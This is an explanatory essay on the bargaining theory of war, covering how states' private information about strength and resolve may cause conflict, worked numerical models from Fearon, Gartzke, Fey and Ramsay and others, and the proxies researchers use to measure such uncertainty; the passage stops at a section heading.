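# Private information about rivals' capabilities: how it is measured and whether it causes conflict

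## Private information and why it could lead to war

In the study of international conflict, private information is something that one state knows about itself and its rival does not, such as how well its army would fight. Political scientists have long held that private information is one of the main reasons why states go to war. The argument is part of the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation. Two governments want different things, and they fight when they cannot find a division that both prefer to fighting. Much of the later work starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which set out to explain how governments that weigh the costs of war could still end up fighting.

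### Why a bargain should exist

Fearon began with the puzzle of why governments fight when both know beforehand that war will destroy lives and property. However the war ends up dividing the territory or whatever else is in dispute, they could have agreed on that division at the start and avoided the destruction. In Fearon's view, many older explanations leave this puzzle unsolved. They show that a war might benefit one state, or that no world government exists to prevent it, but not why a settlement could not have left both sides better off than fighting.

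His example has two states, A and B, dividing 100 dollars. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each of them, and any split from 31/69 to 69/31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the shares *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize, neither prefers war to a division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it is wider when war would be more destructive.

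The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither government enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide the prize. The last assumption looks the most doubtful, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Fearon replied that states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other matters.

### How private information can defeat the bargain

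The two governments still have to find a division inside the range, and here private information gets in the way. Suppose that A makes a demand, which B can only accept or fight. B may be strong, in which case the odds are even as before, or weak, in which case A would win seven times in ten. B knows which it is and A does not. With war still costing each side 20, the values in dollars are these:

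| B's true strength | A's chance of winning | Least that B will accept | War's value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 10 | 50 |
| Strong | 50% | 30 | 30 |

A can demand 70, which B will accept whether it is weak or strong, or it can demand 90, which only a weak B will accept. A strong B will fight, leaving A with a war worth 30. If A thinks there is a three in four chance that B is weak, demanding 90 is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75 on average, which is better than a certain 70. A will then demand 90 and run a one in four risk of war, without having miscalculated. A would do better to demand 70 only if it thought the chance that B is weak was below two in three.

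In this example, B hides its capability, meaning its power to win. It could instead hide its resolve, meaning how much it is willing to lose to get what it wants. Suppose both sides know that the odds are even, but A doesn't know whether B's losses from war would be 20 or 40. B will accept 30 if its losses would be 20, or 10 if they would be 40, so A faces the same choice between demanding 70 and demanding 90. Fearon's formal proof covers hidden resolve. He used it against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, because it shows that two sides may fight even when they agree about their strength.

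Secrets about strength are more dangerous than secrets about costs, however. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), looked for results that hold whatever procedure the two sides use to negotiate. When states hide only their costs, some procedures avoid war altogether. When they hide their strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure that leaves both sides free to refuse a deal carries some risk of war. The dollar example helps show why. At even odds, a 50/50 split is better than war for both sides whatever B's costs are, so A doesn't need to discover them. If B's strength is the secret again and the cost of war falls to 5 for each side, a strong B will insist on 45. A weak B can claim to be strong and collect the same, which leaves A with at most 55. But A still thinks there is a three in four chance that B is weak and expects 60 from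 fighting, so no peaceful settlement satisfies everyone.

B cannot solve the problem by telling A the truth, because a weak B would have a reason to lie. If A believed a claim of strength, it would lower its demand from 90 to 70, and a weak B would gain 20 by making that claim. Both kinds of B would therefore make it, and A would learn nothing. Fearon's explanation depends on this incentive to misrepresent as much as on the private information itself. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that some "blustering in St. Petersburg" was certain. Mobilizing troops, building weapons or signing an alliance treaty is more persuasive than words, because these actions carry burdens that a weaker or less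 willing state may not want to take on. Some of them are convincing because they risk war, and they sometimes cause one.

A state may also want to look weaker than it is, or at least to keep quiet about its strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. They could not simply announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia's leaders therefore still thought they were in a position of great strength, and kept refusing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria.

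### Outcome uncertainty, mutual optimism and commitment problems

Private information is different from outcome uncertainty, which is not knowing who would win, though the two are easy to confuse. The outcome of a war between two evenly matched armies is uncertain even if neither has private information. In Fearon's original example, war is a coin toss, but both sides know the odds and can easily find a bargain.

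Mutual optimism is more closely related to private information. It means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, as Russia's and Japan's did in 1904. A small excess only narrows the range of splits that both sides would accept. If they are dividing something worth 100 and war costs each side 20, the estimates must add up to more than 1.4 before no acceptable split remains. If both sides feel sure of victory, each values war at 80, and no split of 100 can give both that much.

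Private information can produce mutual optimism, but so can other things. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric, or analysts with the same facts may reason differently about a complicated problem. Fearon considered neither fully rational, because on the standard definition two rational observers with the same information should reach the same estimate. Evidence that two governments were overconfident is therefore not enough to show that private information was the cause. Fearon also questioned how often hidden capability matters. If it often did, leaders in a crisis should take a rival's firmness as a sign of strength and lower their own estimate of winning. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very commonly revised their view of a rival's resolve. This is a difficulty for the part of the theory that concerns capability, and he allowed that differences in reasoning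 might explain more disagreements about strength than private information does.

The main rival explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even without private information. It arises when a side cannot bind itself to keep a bargain later. Suppose that A and B have 100 dollars to divide this year and another 100 next year, and that the winner of a war takes everything from then on. War still costs each side 20. B has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year, but A is growing stronger, and next year B's chance will be only 20 percent. Fighting next year would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to B, so A could take all of the second 100. The most A can offer now is all of the first 100. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to B, so B attacks. Both sides would do better than this if A gave B 150 over the two years, but A would have no reason to keep that promise once it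 was strong.

Fearon explained preventive wars, which a declining state starts before its rival can overtake it, as the result of commitment problems. He thought German fear of growing Russian power had combined with private information in 1914, so a single war can have both causes. Powell (2006) has since argued that disputes over indivisible things are also commitment problems, which leaves commitment problems and private information as the two explanations a test has to distinguish.

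### The data that researchers use

States nearly always have some secrets, and Fearon conceded that their presence alone cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, went further and argued that we cannot predict whether a particular dispute will end in war. Statistical studies instead look for patterns across many cases, usually with data from Correlates of War, a research project that compiles records of conflict and national power since 1816.

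Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists militarized disputes up to 2014, which are occasions when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The severity scale runs up to 5, which means war, but a dispute can be far milder. In the codebook for a rival dataset, University of Alabama (2023) researchers class a threat to declare war at level 2 and an alert or a mobilization at level 3. Their project began as a correction of errors in the original collection, so the codings are open to dispute. The data include both the Crimean War and a one-day fortification of the border between Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan in 2005. This range matters for any test of the theory because a factor that makes disputes more frequent does not necessarily make wars more frequent.

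Researchers arrange the data by dyad-year, which is one pair of states in one year, so that they also count the occasions when nothing happened. The United States and Canada in 1920 make one dyad-year, and the same pair in 1921 makes another. The dyad remains the most common unit for studying how states interact, according to *Ties That Bias in International Conflict* (2021). One dyad-year can include several disputes. Italy and France, for example, had three separate disputes in 1860 but contribute only one dyad-year, according to the documentation of peacesciencer, a software package for assembling such data. Researchers typically test whether some feature of the pair, such as how evenly matched the two states are, makes a dispute more likely to begin in that year.

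For strength, the most widely used measure is the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* supplies it for every year from 1816 to 2022. It has six components:

- military expenditure
- military personnel
- energy consumption
- iron and steel production
- urban population
- total population

The project calculates a state's share of the world total for each of the six components, then averages the shares. A state with 20 percent of the world's soldiers and 8 percent of each other component would score (0.20 + 5 × 0.08) / 6 = 0.10. Scores can range from 0 to 1. According to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc* documentation, the United States in 1945 has the highest score on record. The quality of the underlying data varies considerably. In an earlier version, a typing error in the number of Russian military personnel for 2000 gave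 Russia a score of 0.11 instead of 0.05.

Even with perfect figures, CINC would measure only size. *The Balance of Power and War* compares the index with nine components of national power listed by Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations. They include military preparedness, national morale, and the quality of a country's diplomacy and government, none of which CINC measures directly. It also leaves out the training of troops, the skill of commanders and the plan of attack. Japan's advantages in 1904 were largely of this kind. CINC mostly covers things a rival government could count for itself, and a government that wants to surprise an enemy will take care to hide what it leaves out.

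The theory is about the part of a state's strength that its rival could not see, but researchers usually see less of the state's strength than the rival did.

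## Working out what the theory predicts

Before choosing data, a researcher needs a prediction that the data could contradict. "Private information causes war" is too vague, because peaceful rivals keep secrets too. The researcher has to specify how the cases that end in war differ from the rest. Gartzke based his doubts about predicting single disputes on how rational governments respond to uncertainty.

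### Why the same uncertainty comes before war and peace

Suppose A does not know how small a share B would accept. If A asks for too much they fight, and if it asks for less they settle, but A is equally unsure in both cases. Gartzke thought that if governments are rational, no other feature of the two states could show in advance when A will ask for too much. A will already have allowed for any feature it knows about when choosing its demand, and a feature it does not know about cannot affect that demand. The mistakes that remain look random to everyone involved. He compared A to an archer who has already corrected for the wind, so that where the arrow lands depends on something peculiar to that shot. He therefore placed war in the error term, the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables leave unexplained.

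A researcher working decades later may know more than A did, for example from B's archives. Gartzke accepted that this knowledge could help predict a war, but not explain A's decision, since A did not have it. He also warned against the circular argument that B must have been strong or determined because it fought.

If Gartzke was right, a case study can show very little about this cause of war. A historian may find that A was unsure of B's strength in the month before a war, but the same uncertainty was also present in disputes that ended peacefully. A case of great uncertainty without war doesn't refute the theory either, because the theory allows for such cases. Gartzke therefore preferred large samples that include the peaceful disputes, which he called a "shadow sample". In his numerical example the chance of war was 50 percent, so he expected states that met the theory's conditions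 to fight about half the time. That would have been an unusually definite prediction, which a researcher could have tested by collecting the disputes that met the conditions and checking whether about half became wars.

He also allowed for a weaker test. If some pairs of states face more uncertainty than others, those pairs should fight more often.

### The corrected calculation

The 50 percent was a mistake, which Gartzke later helped to correct in *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003). The paper kept the original example but worked out A's best demand correctly. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to win a war over it. War would cost A 20. It would cost B between 0 and *C*, with every amount in that range equally likely, and *C* is at most 50. B knows its own cost, but A knows only the range. A makes a single demand *d*, and B either accepts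 it or goes to war.

War is worth 50 minus its cost to B, and accepting leaves it with 100 − *d*. B will therefore fight if its cost is less than *d* − 50, which has a probability of (*d* − 50)/*C*. War is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to A, so A can expect on average

(*d* − 50)/*C* × 30 + [1 − (*d* − 50)/*C*] × *d*.

If A raises its demand by 1, it gains 1 whenever B still accepts. However, the increase also turns a fraction 1/*C* of the cases from peace into war, and in each of those A gets 30 instead of *d*. The best demand is where the gain and the loss balance:

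1 − (*d* − 50)/*C* = (*d* − 30)/*C*, which gives *d* = 40 + *C*/2.

Putting this demand back into (*d* − 50)/*C* gives a probability of war of 1/2 − 10/*C*.

In the original version, A demanded 50 + *C*/2, the most that a B with average costs would accept. Gartzke had overlooked A's own costs of war, which should lead A to demand less. If *C* is 40, his formula has A demanding 70, and half of all Bs would fight. That demand is worth 50 to A on average, which A could get without risk by asking for an even split. The corrected demand is 60, which only a quarter of Bs would fight over and which is worth 52.5 on average. The risk of war is highest, at 30 percent, when *C* is 50, and falls to zero once *C* is 20 or less. It would be 50 percent only if war cost A nothing.

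The theory therefore doesn't predict a single rate of war. If 15 percent of the disputes in a sample ended in war, a researcher would need to know A's cost and the range of B's possible costs in each dispute to tell whether this agrees with the theory. Coletta and Gartzke thought that even comparing groups of disputes would be difficult, because these two quantities may change together. For example, war may be more costly for democracies than for other states, but the range of their rivals' possible costs may also differ.

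A small extension of their example shows how this could mislead. Let B's cost be 25 on average, and let every amount between 25 − *s* and 25 + *s* be equally likely, so that a larger *s* means more uncertainty without changing the average. If war costs A the amount *a*, the same method gives a probability of war of 3/4 − (25 + *a*)/(4*s*), or zero when this is negative. Some values are:

| | B's cost is between 5 and 45 (*s* = 20) | B's cost is between 0 and 50 (*s* = 25) |
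|---|---|---|
| War costs A 10 | 31% | 40% |
| War costs A 40 | 0% | 10% |

In both rows, more uncertainty means more war. But researchers can only study the pairs of states that history provides. If their data contain mostly pairs like the top left and the bottom right, the more uncertain pairs will fight less often, at 10 percent against 31 percent. This could easily happen if, for example, states know least about distant rivals, which are also expensive to attack. The researchers would then report that uncertainty makes peace more likely, even though the theory is true by construction in this example.

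### When the secret is strength

A's uncertainty has been about B's costs so far. If the secret is B's strength, there is a further difficulty even when costs are the same everywhere. Suppose again that the prize is 100, and that war costs each side 10. A would win with probability 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one. As in the earlier example of a weak or strong B, A must choose between a safe demand, here 40, and a risky one, here 70. If B is strong, the risky demand leads to a war worth 20 to A. If *w* is the probability that B is weak, demanding 70 is worth

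70*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 + 50*w*,

which is more than 40 when *w* is above 0.4.

Variance, the usual statistical measure of uncertainty, shows how widely the possibilities are spread. It is the same whether *w* is 0.3 or 0.7, because A is equally unsure in both cases and just leans the other way. But if A puts *w* at 0.3, it demands 40 and never fights. At 0.7, it demands 70 and fights 30 percent of the time if its estimate is accurate. Variance is greatest when *w* is 0.5, where the risk of war is 50 percent. The risk is higher, nearly 60 percent, when *w* is just above 0.4, and it is zero below 0.4.

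A measure of A's uncertainty therefore misses what A thinks is likely, and proxies for uncertainty miss it too. For example, researchers have used parity of power, meaning that two states look evenly matched, but parity doesn't show whether A expects B to be weaker or stronger than it looks.

In both examples, A makes one demand and B must accept it or fight. Real negotiations are rarely so simple, but the difference Fey and Ramsay found between secret costs and secret strength does not depend on the bargaining procedure. They showed this using the revelation principle, a theorem from economics. By this principle, whatever two sides can achieve by bargaining, they could also achieve through a procedure in which each finds it best to report its secrets truthfully. If no such procedure can guarantee peace, no form of bargaining can.

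Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that tests should measure secrets about costs separately from secrets about strength, because a measure that mixes them will average effects that ought to differ. If the secret is about costs, a better way of negotiating might remove the danger of war entirely. If it is about strength and the costs of war are low, an outside power may have to subsidize the settlement, and Fey and Ramsay showed how this could work. They also found that when only costs are secret, a state is never more likely to fight with higher costs of war than with lower ones, whatever the negotiating procedure. This prediction concerns the size of the costs rather than the amount of uncertainty.

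### Whether mutual optimism can cause war

Researchers can sometimes measure mutual optimism by adding together the chances of winning that leaders on each side wrote down. But it is a difficult starting point, because theorists disagree about whether rational governments could go to war because of it.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) makes the case against and illustrates it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, because it beats three of Bob's six possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and refuse to play with a 3 or less. If he agrees, he has at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can only tie or lose, and she should refuse. Bob can work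 this out too, so he will also refuse with a 4, and then a 5 is no longer good enough for Alice either. Only a 6 is left, and two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so they never play, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay argued that states should reason similarly. If a rival is willing to fight after seeing its own secret reports, those reports are probably encouraging, and this should make a state less confident. They proved that war cannot happen in any model where both sides must be willing to fight and either can choose a settlement instead. They wanted a setting in which mutual optimism was the only possible cause of war, so that they could see whether it was enough to cause one. They did not claim that all real crises are like this.

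Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that the result depends entirely on the second condition. That condition lets one state impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight than accept the terms, which no state can do in a real crisis. They instead used the standard model, in which A makes an offer and B, which may be strong or weak, can reject it. They called A optimistic if it thinks B is likely enough to be weak to justify a risky demand, and B optimistic if it is strong. War then happens if and only if both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay had objected that in such models B starts the war alone. Slantchev and Tarar answered that A could always have made an offer that a strong B would accept, so A also chose to risk war.

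This answer seems right for their model, but it depends on what they mean by optimistic. In the example with odds of 0.6 and 0.3, A's estimate of its own chance is 0.3 + 0.3*w* and a strong B's is 0.7, so the two add up to 1 + 0.3*w*. If mutual optimism means that the estimates add up to more than one, it exists whenever B is strong and A thinks B could be weak. When *w* is 0.3, the total is 1.09 and A and B settle. Once the total passes 1.12, A takes the gamble and they fight. Between 1.12 and 1.2, both would still prefer some division to war on their own estimates, but A passes it up in the hope of getting more. A researcher who found in the archives that the two governments' estimates added up to 1.1 still could not tell from that total alone whether the theory predicted war.

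*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) shows that even two pessimistic states may fight if either can start a war alone and both have secrets about their strength. In one of the paper's examples, a third of states have a hidden weakness and the rest are sound. Two sound states have even odds, as do two weak ones, but a sound state beats a weak one 65 percent of the time. A peaceful settlement gives each side half of the prize. A sound state that knows nothing about its opponent has a 55 percent chance of winning. If it loses the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting, war is worth 45 percent of the prize to it, which is less than the settlement.

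But suppose that all sound states attack and weak ones do not. If a sound state faces another sound state, there will be a war whatever it does. Its decision matters only if the opponent is weak, and fighting a weak opponent is worth 65 − 10 = 55 percent, so it attacks. War follows unless both states are weak, so it happens in eight cases out of nine. The same model has a second solution in which neither state attacks, because each expects the other not to. Identical states with identical information could therefore fight in eight cases out of nine or not at all, and measuring their uncertainty would not reveal which.

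Debs's *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* defended mutual optimism on different grounds. The dice players can infer something from each other's willingness to play because a good number is the only reason to agree. But a state may attack either because it has good news about the military balance or because it cares so much about the dispute that it will fight even with poor odds. Its rival cannot tell which, so the rival need not lose confidence. In Debs's account of July 1914, Russian officials doubted that they would win but preferred war because their resolve was high. When Russia mobilized, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated, since the mobilization seemed to justify their own plans to attack.

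This helps explain Fearon's puzzle that leaders facing a firm opponent revise their view of its resolve but hardly ever of its strength. If firmness can come from either resolve or strength, these leaders may be reasoning correctly. This also makes public statements poor evidence of what leaders believe. Debs noted that predicting a quick victory protects leaders' honor and encourages their troops, so leaders who fight out of resolve have reason to predict one even if they don't expect one.

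### When new information makes war more likely

Because uncertainty is hard to measure, researchers can instead look for events that reduce it. A border skirmish, a weapons test or a foreign war may reveal how well an army fights. The theory that uncertainty causes war does not always predict that such events will make war less likely.

In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) considers a state, A, that thinks its chance of winning a war against B could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. B knows the true figure. Before making its demand, A sees one piece of evidence, such as the result of a skirmish. The probability that this evidence is good news equals A's chance of winning the war. Suppose that war costs each side 10 percent of the prize. With no evidence, A demands 90 percent of the prize and the risk of war is 80 percent. After bad news, A demands only 70 percent, but the risk rises to 84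 percent. A is now less uncertain, since the variance of its belief has fallen by a third, but it has also learned that B is probably strong. A doesn't lower its demand enough to keep the risk at 80 percent, because war costs little enough that it is still willing to gamble.

After good news, the risk is about 67 percent. Good and bad news are equally likely beforehand, so the average risk with evidence is about 76 percent, lower than without it. Learning therefore reduces the risk on average in this example, but a researcher who looked only at states that had just lost a skirmish would conclude that it raises the risk. Bad news raises the risk whenever the combined costs of war are less than a quarter of the prize. When those costs are more than three quarters of the prize, good news can raise it instead.

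Fey showed that the risk of war eventually goes to zero as evidence accumulates. But for any fixed number of skirmishes, there are costs of war at which most possible results make war more likely than it would be with no evidence. With five skirmishes, the chance of such a result can be at least five in six, although this may require very low costs. The finding also holds if losing a battle weakens the loser as well as revealing its weakness. Fey concluded that studies of the average effect of battlefield information might find no effect, or might contradict each other.

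In that model, A receives the evidence by chance, but states also decide how much to find out, including about themselves. A government may not know how well its army would perform until it holds a secret exercise. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to discover its own strength before a rival makes it an offer, without the rival seeing whether it has done so. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, by Meirowitz and Sartori, had already shown that states have reasons to keep each other uncertain by arming in secret. A state that tests itself, however, may also find that it is weaker than it thought.

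In this example, the prize is 100 and war costs each side 10. B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent, and at first neither side knows it. War is therefore worth between 25 and 55 to B, and 40 on average. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how the outcome depends on what B must pay to learn its strength.

| B's cost of learning | How often B learns | What A offers B | Risk of war |
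|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 45 | 33% |
| 2 | 97% | 44 | 35% |
| 3 | 90% | 42 | 40% |
| 4 | Never | 40 | 0% |

When learning costs little, B always learns. A expects this and offers 45, and B fights if it has discovered that war is worth more than 45 to it. When learning costs 3, B would not learn if it expected an offer of 45, because it would probably accept that offer anyway. But if B never learned, A would offer only 40, and B would then want to know whether it could do better by fighting. As a result, B usually learns, and A offers about 42. The smaller offer leads to more wars than the reduced learning prevents. Once learning costs more than 3.75, B never learns, and it accepts an offer of 40.

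Private information exists only when B has learned something. From the first row to the third, private information becomes less common and war becomes more common. A researcher with data from only these rows would find that private information is correlated with peace, even though B never fights without it in this example. Adding the last row could reverse the correlation.

Learning can even prevent a war. Suppose that B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. It would now take a large offer to satisfy a very strong B, so if A thinks B knows its strength, A will offer only 35. If B does know, it will fight 60 percent of the time. If B doesn't know, it still expects war to be worth 40, so it will always refuse the offer and fight. B's ignorance makes war more likely here because A wrongly thinks B knows its own strength.

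The effect of uncertainty itself is a separate question in the model. When B's unknown strength affects only its chance of winning, Gibilisco and colleagues found that more initial uncertainty never lowers the risk of war. It can lower the risk if B is also unsure of its own costs, but only when uncertainty is high and learning is moderately costly. When only costs are uncertain, this exception falls outside Fearon's puzzle, which assumes that a bargain exists. The exception requires some versions of B to gain more from the fighting itself than A would lose by it, and in those cases no division of the prize could satisfy both sides.

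The finding about strength seems to conflict with the earlier example, where the risk was higher at *w* just above 0.4 than at 0.5 despite less uncertainty. But changing *w* also changes how strong A expects B to be, whereas Gibilisco and colleagues widened the range of possible strengths around a fixed average. In an earlier model by Reed (2003), as Fey described it, there was also less war when uncertainty fell and the average stayed the same. Greater uncertainty about strength should therefore go with more war when the states being compared have similar costs of fighting and similar expectations about who is stronger.

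The best tests of the theory may be events that inform everyone at once. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev (2025) on gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. When cannons were new, nobody was sure how effective they were, and this uncertainty encouraged conflict. Conflict declined as later battles led states to agree on what cannons could do. A battle that all of Europe hears about avoids part of the problem with secret exercises, because each government knows that its rivals have heard the news too. The news may still change who expects to win, and a government with many cannons would have raised its demands.

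## Choosing an indirect indicator of uncertainty

Events as informative as the early artillery battles are rare, and most researchers want to compare typical pairs of states in ordinary years. Nobody recorded how much those states were hiding from each other, so researchers use a proxy, an observable quantity that should be higher when the two sides know less about each other. A good proxy would track private information closely and have no other connection with war, but none of the common ones clearly meets both conditions.

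### Parity of power

Parity is a convenient proxy because a researcher can calculate it for any pair of states from the Correlates of War capability index. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argued for using it. In his model, as in the earlier examples, a challenger makes a demand without knowing the least that the defender would accept. Reed argued that this information gap is widest between states of equal power. Consistent with this, he found in a statistical analysis that militarized conflict becomes more likely as two states approach parity.

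Private information about strength might matter more when two states are evenly matched. Suppose that a state's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that state B may be 20 percent stronger or weaker than it appears to state A. If A has a strength of 100 and B appears to have the same, A's chance of winning is about 45.5 percent (100/220) if B is strong and 55.6 percent (100/180) if B is weak, a difference of about 10 points. If A instead has a strength of 900, its chances are about 88.2 and 91.8 percent, a difference of less than 4 points.

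If A thinks a strong and a weak B are equally likely, it will risk war only when each side's cost is less than half of this gap. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 3, A will accept a 50 percent risk of war with its equal but will make the much smaller state an offer that it is sure to accept. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, found a similar threshold in a model of a government facing an opposing group of unknown military power. The government divides resources in a way that guarantees peace when uncertainty is low, but accepts a risk of war when uncertainty is high. A proxy could therefore have no visible effect among pairs with little private information and a large effect among the rest.

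Reed's argument works less well if the secret is about costs. In Coletta and Gartzke's example, where war costs A 20 and costs B anything up to 40, A demands 60 at even odds and a quarter of Bs fight. If A's chance of winning were 80 percent, A would demand 90 by the same method, and a quarter of Bs would still fight. Powell (1996) noted that theorists already disagreed about how the distribution of power affects the probability of war. Fearon found that it has no effect, while Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman found that war is least likely when power is uneven. Parity may therefore be a reasonable proxy for secrets about strength, but there is no obvious reason for it to follow secrets about resolve.

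Parity also reflects things other than private information. Two states often become equal because one is overtaking the other, and the resulting commitment problem would produce more war near parity even if both governments knew everything about each other. Studying pairs that have been equal for decades can help separate the explanations. If these pairs also have many disputes, a recent shift in power cannot be the reason. If they have few, the result is harder to interpret, since old rivals may also have learned more about each other.

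The capability index may also be unable to identify equally matched states. The usual measure is the ratio of the two states' capabilities. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a short summary of research on a newer measure, reports that this ratio predicts the outcomes of conflicts no better than guessing. The researchers used machine learning to build a better predictor, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same data. With this score, conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits was much stronger than the other, not when the two were equal. If the summary is accurate, this is a serious problem for using parity as a proxy for uncertainty, because conflict does not peak at parity when relative strength is measured better.

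### Why another measure of uncertainty points towards peace

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, wanted to measure how hard it is to predict who would win a war that other states might join. They considered parity and similar proxies imprecise and theoretically inappropriate, and built a measure that works for a system with any number of states. They found that uncertainty makes conflict less likely.

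Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* explains that uncertainty is greatest under this measure when there are many powerful states of equal strength, because any of them could enter a war and change the result. It is low when one state is so strong that no other state's intervention would matter. The measure gives stronger states more weight. Bas and Schub also made a regional version, which counts the states in the same part of the world, all the major powers, and any state that borders one of the two rivals.

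Their analysis measured conflict by the onset of militarized disputes and controlled for distance, shared borders, type of government, alliances and existing rivalries. When uncertainty in the whole system rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 percent, and the expected number of conflicts per year fell from around 11 to less than 1. The yearly result deserves more caution because it compares whole years, so other changes over the same decades, such as in the number of states or the spread of nuclear weapons, could explain part of it. Regional uncertainty was also associated with fewer conflicts per year, but its effect on the probability of a conflict was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

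Reed's findings and Bas and Schub's can both be right, because the two studies measured different kinds of uncertainty. Bas and Schub measured outcome uncertainty, which the two sides can share and which could make them cautious if they dislike gambling. Suppose each government's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it gets. An even chance of winning 100 is then worth the same to it as a certain 25, because 0.5 × √100 = 5 and 5² = 25. Even before counting the costs of war, two equal governments value fighting at 25 each, which leaves 50 of the 100 to bargain over. If the odds were 90 to 10, fighting would be worth 81 to the stronger government and 1 to the weaker one, which would leave only 18.

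Parity therefore has two opposing effects on the risk of war. It widens the range of bargains that both sides prefer to war, but if Reed is right, it also makes the end of that range harder for the challenger to identify. A study that uses parity as its only measure will find only the combined effect, which could raise the risk in one set of cases and lower it in another.

A case can also be highly uncertain by one study's measure but not by the other's. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary was so much stronger than Serbia that a measure based only on the two countries would suggest little uncertainty. But nobody could be sure how a war would end if Russia, Germany and France joined it, so a measure based on the whole system would suggest high uncertainty.

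Neither approach shows what one government knew and the other did not. Bas and Schub used largely public information about power, so their result cannot show that private information leads to peace. Governments can keep secret whether a third state will join a war, for example by making a secret alliance, but a count of powerful states does not show who knew.

### New leaders

A change of leader is a more direct sign of missing information, because a rival has had little chance to observe how the new leader behaves. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models a state whose successive leaders may differ in resolve, which only the leader in question knows. Reputation makes the problem worse. If a new leader who gives way today must concede 10 more in each of the next three disputes than one who stands firm, standing firm is worthwhile even if it means losing 20 today. The rival knows that a weak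 leader might stand firm for this reason, so early firmness is not very convincing evidence of resolve.

The rival may also want to test the newcomer. Amanda Licht, a political scientist at Binghamton University, called this a trap because both leaders would prefer to avoid real fighting, but the rival is tempted to try forcing concessions from someone who might be weak. Her paper with Wu and Wolford, *Same as the Old Boss?*, argues that the trap requires that the leader's resolve be uncertain and that the two states expect to keep dealing with each other. Among democracies, the trap should be most likely when the new leader has no connection to the old leader's supporting coalition. This allows a more precise test. If new leaders are dangerous because their rivals know little about them, a successor from the same coalition should cause less trouble than an outsider.

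Even if a test showed that new leaders have more disputes, it would be evidence about uncertainty over resolve, not capability, because an election leaves a state's army much the same. Fey and Ramsay's results differ for these two kinds of private information, so evidence about one should not count as evidence about the other.

A new leader may also change the risk of war for reasons other than uncertainty. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which uses evidence from ancient China, attributes the effect of turnover to the domestic constraints that successors face at first, whatever their absolute strength. A rival could see these constraints clearly and still choose that moment to make demands. New leaders may also want different things from their predecessors, which could create a dispute even if everyone knew exactly what they wanted.

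The timing of leadership changes is a further difficulty. In Wolford's model, a leader's chance of losing office depends on how the bargaining goes and how conflicts end, so a dangerous dispute may cause a change of leader as well as result from one. Studying only leaders who died of natural causes could reduce this problem, but rivals may still see a change coming. According to PoliSciData's summary of another study, states accepted an unfavourable peace when they expected the other side's leader to leave soon, in the hope of better terms afterwards. If this is common, an outgoing leader's last years will be unusually peaceful, and comparing them with a new leader's first years will exaggerate how dangerous new leaders are.

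The disputes that occur are also a selected sample. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, warned that looking for leaders who were harmed by a bad reputation gives biased results, because strategic behaviour keeps such cases out of the data. A leader who would suffer badly from backing down will try to avoid disputes that might require it. They also noted that it is often unclear whether a reputation belongs to the leader or the state. If it belongs to the state, a new leader inherits it, and turnover creates less uncertainty than researchers assume when they use it as a proxy.

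### Democratic allies

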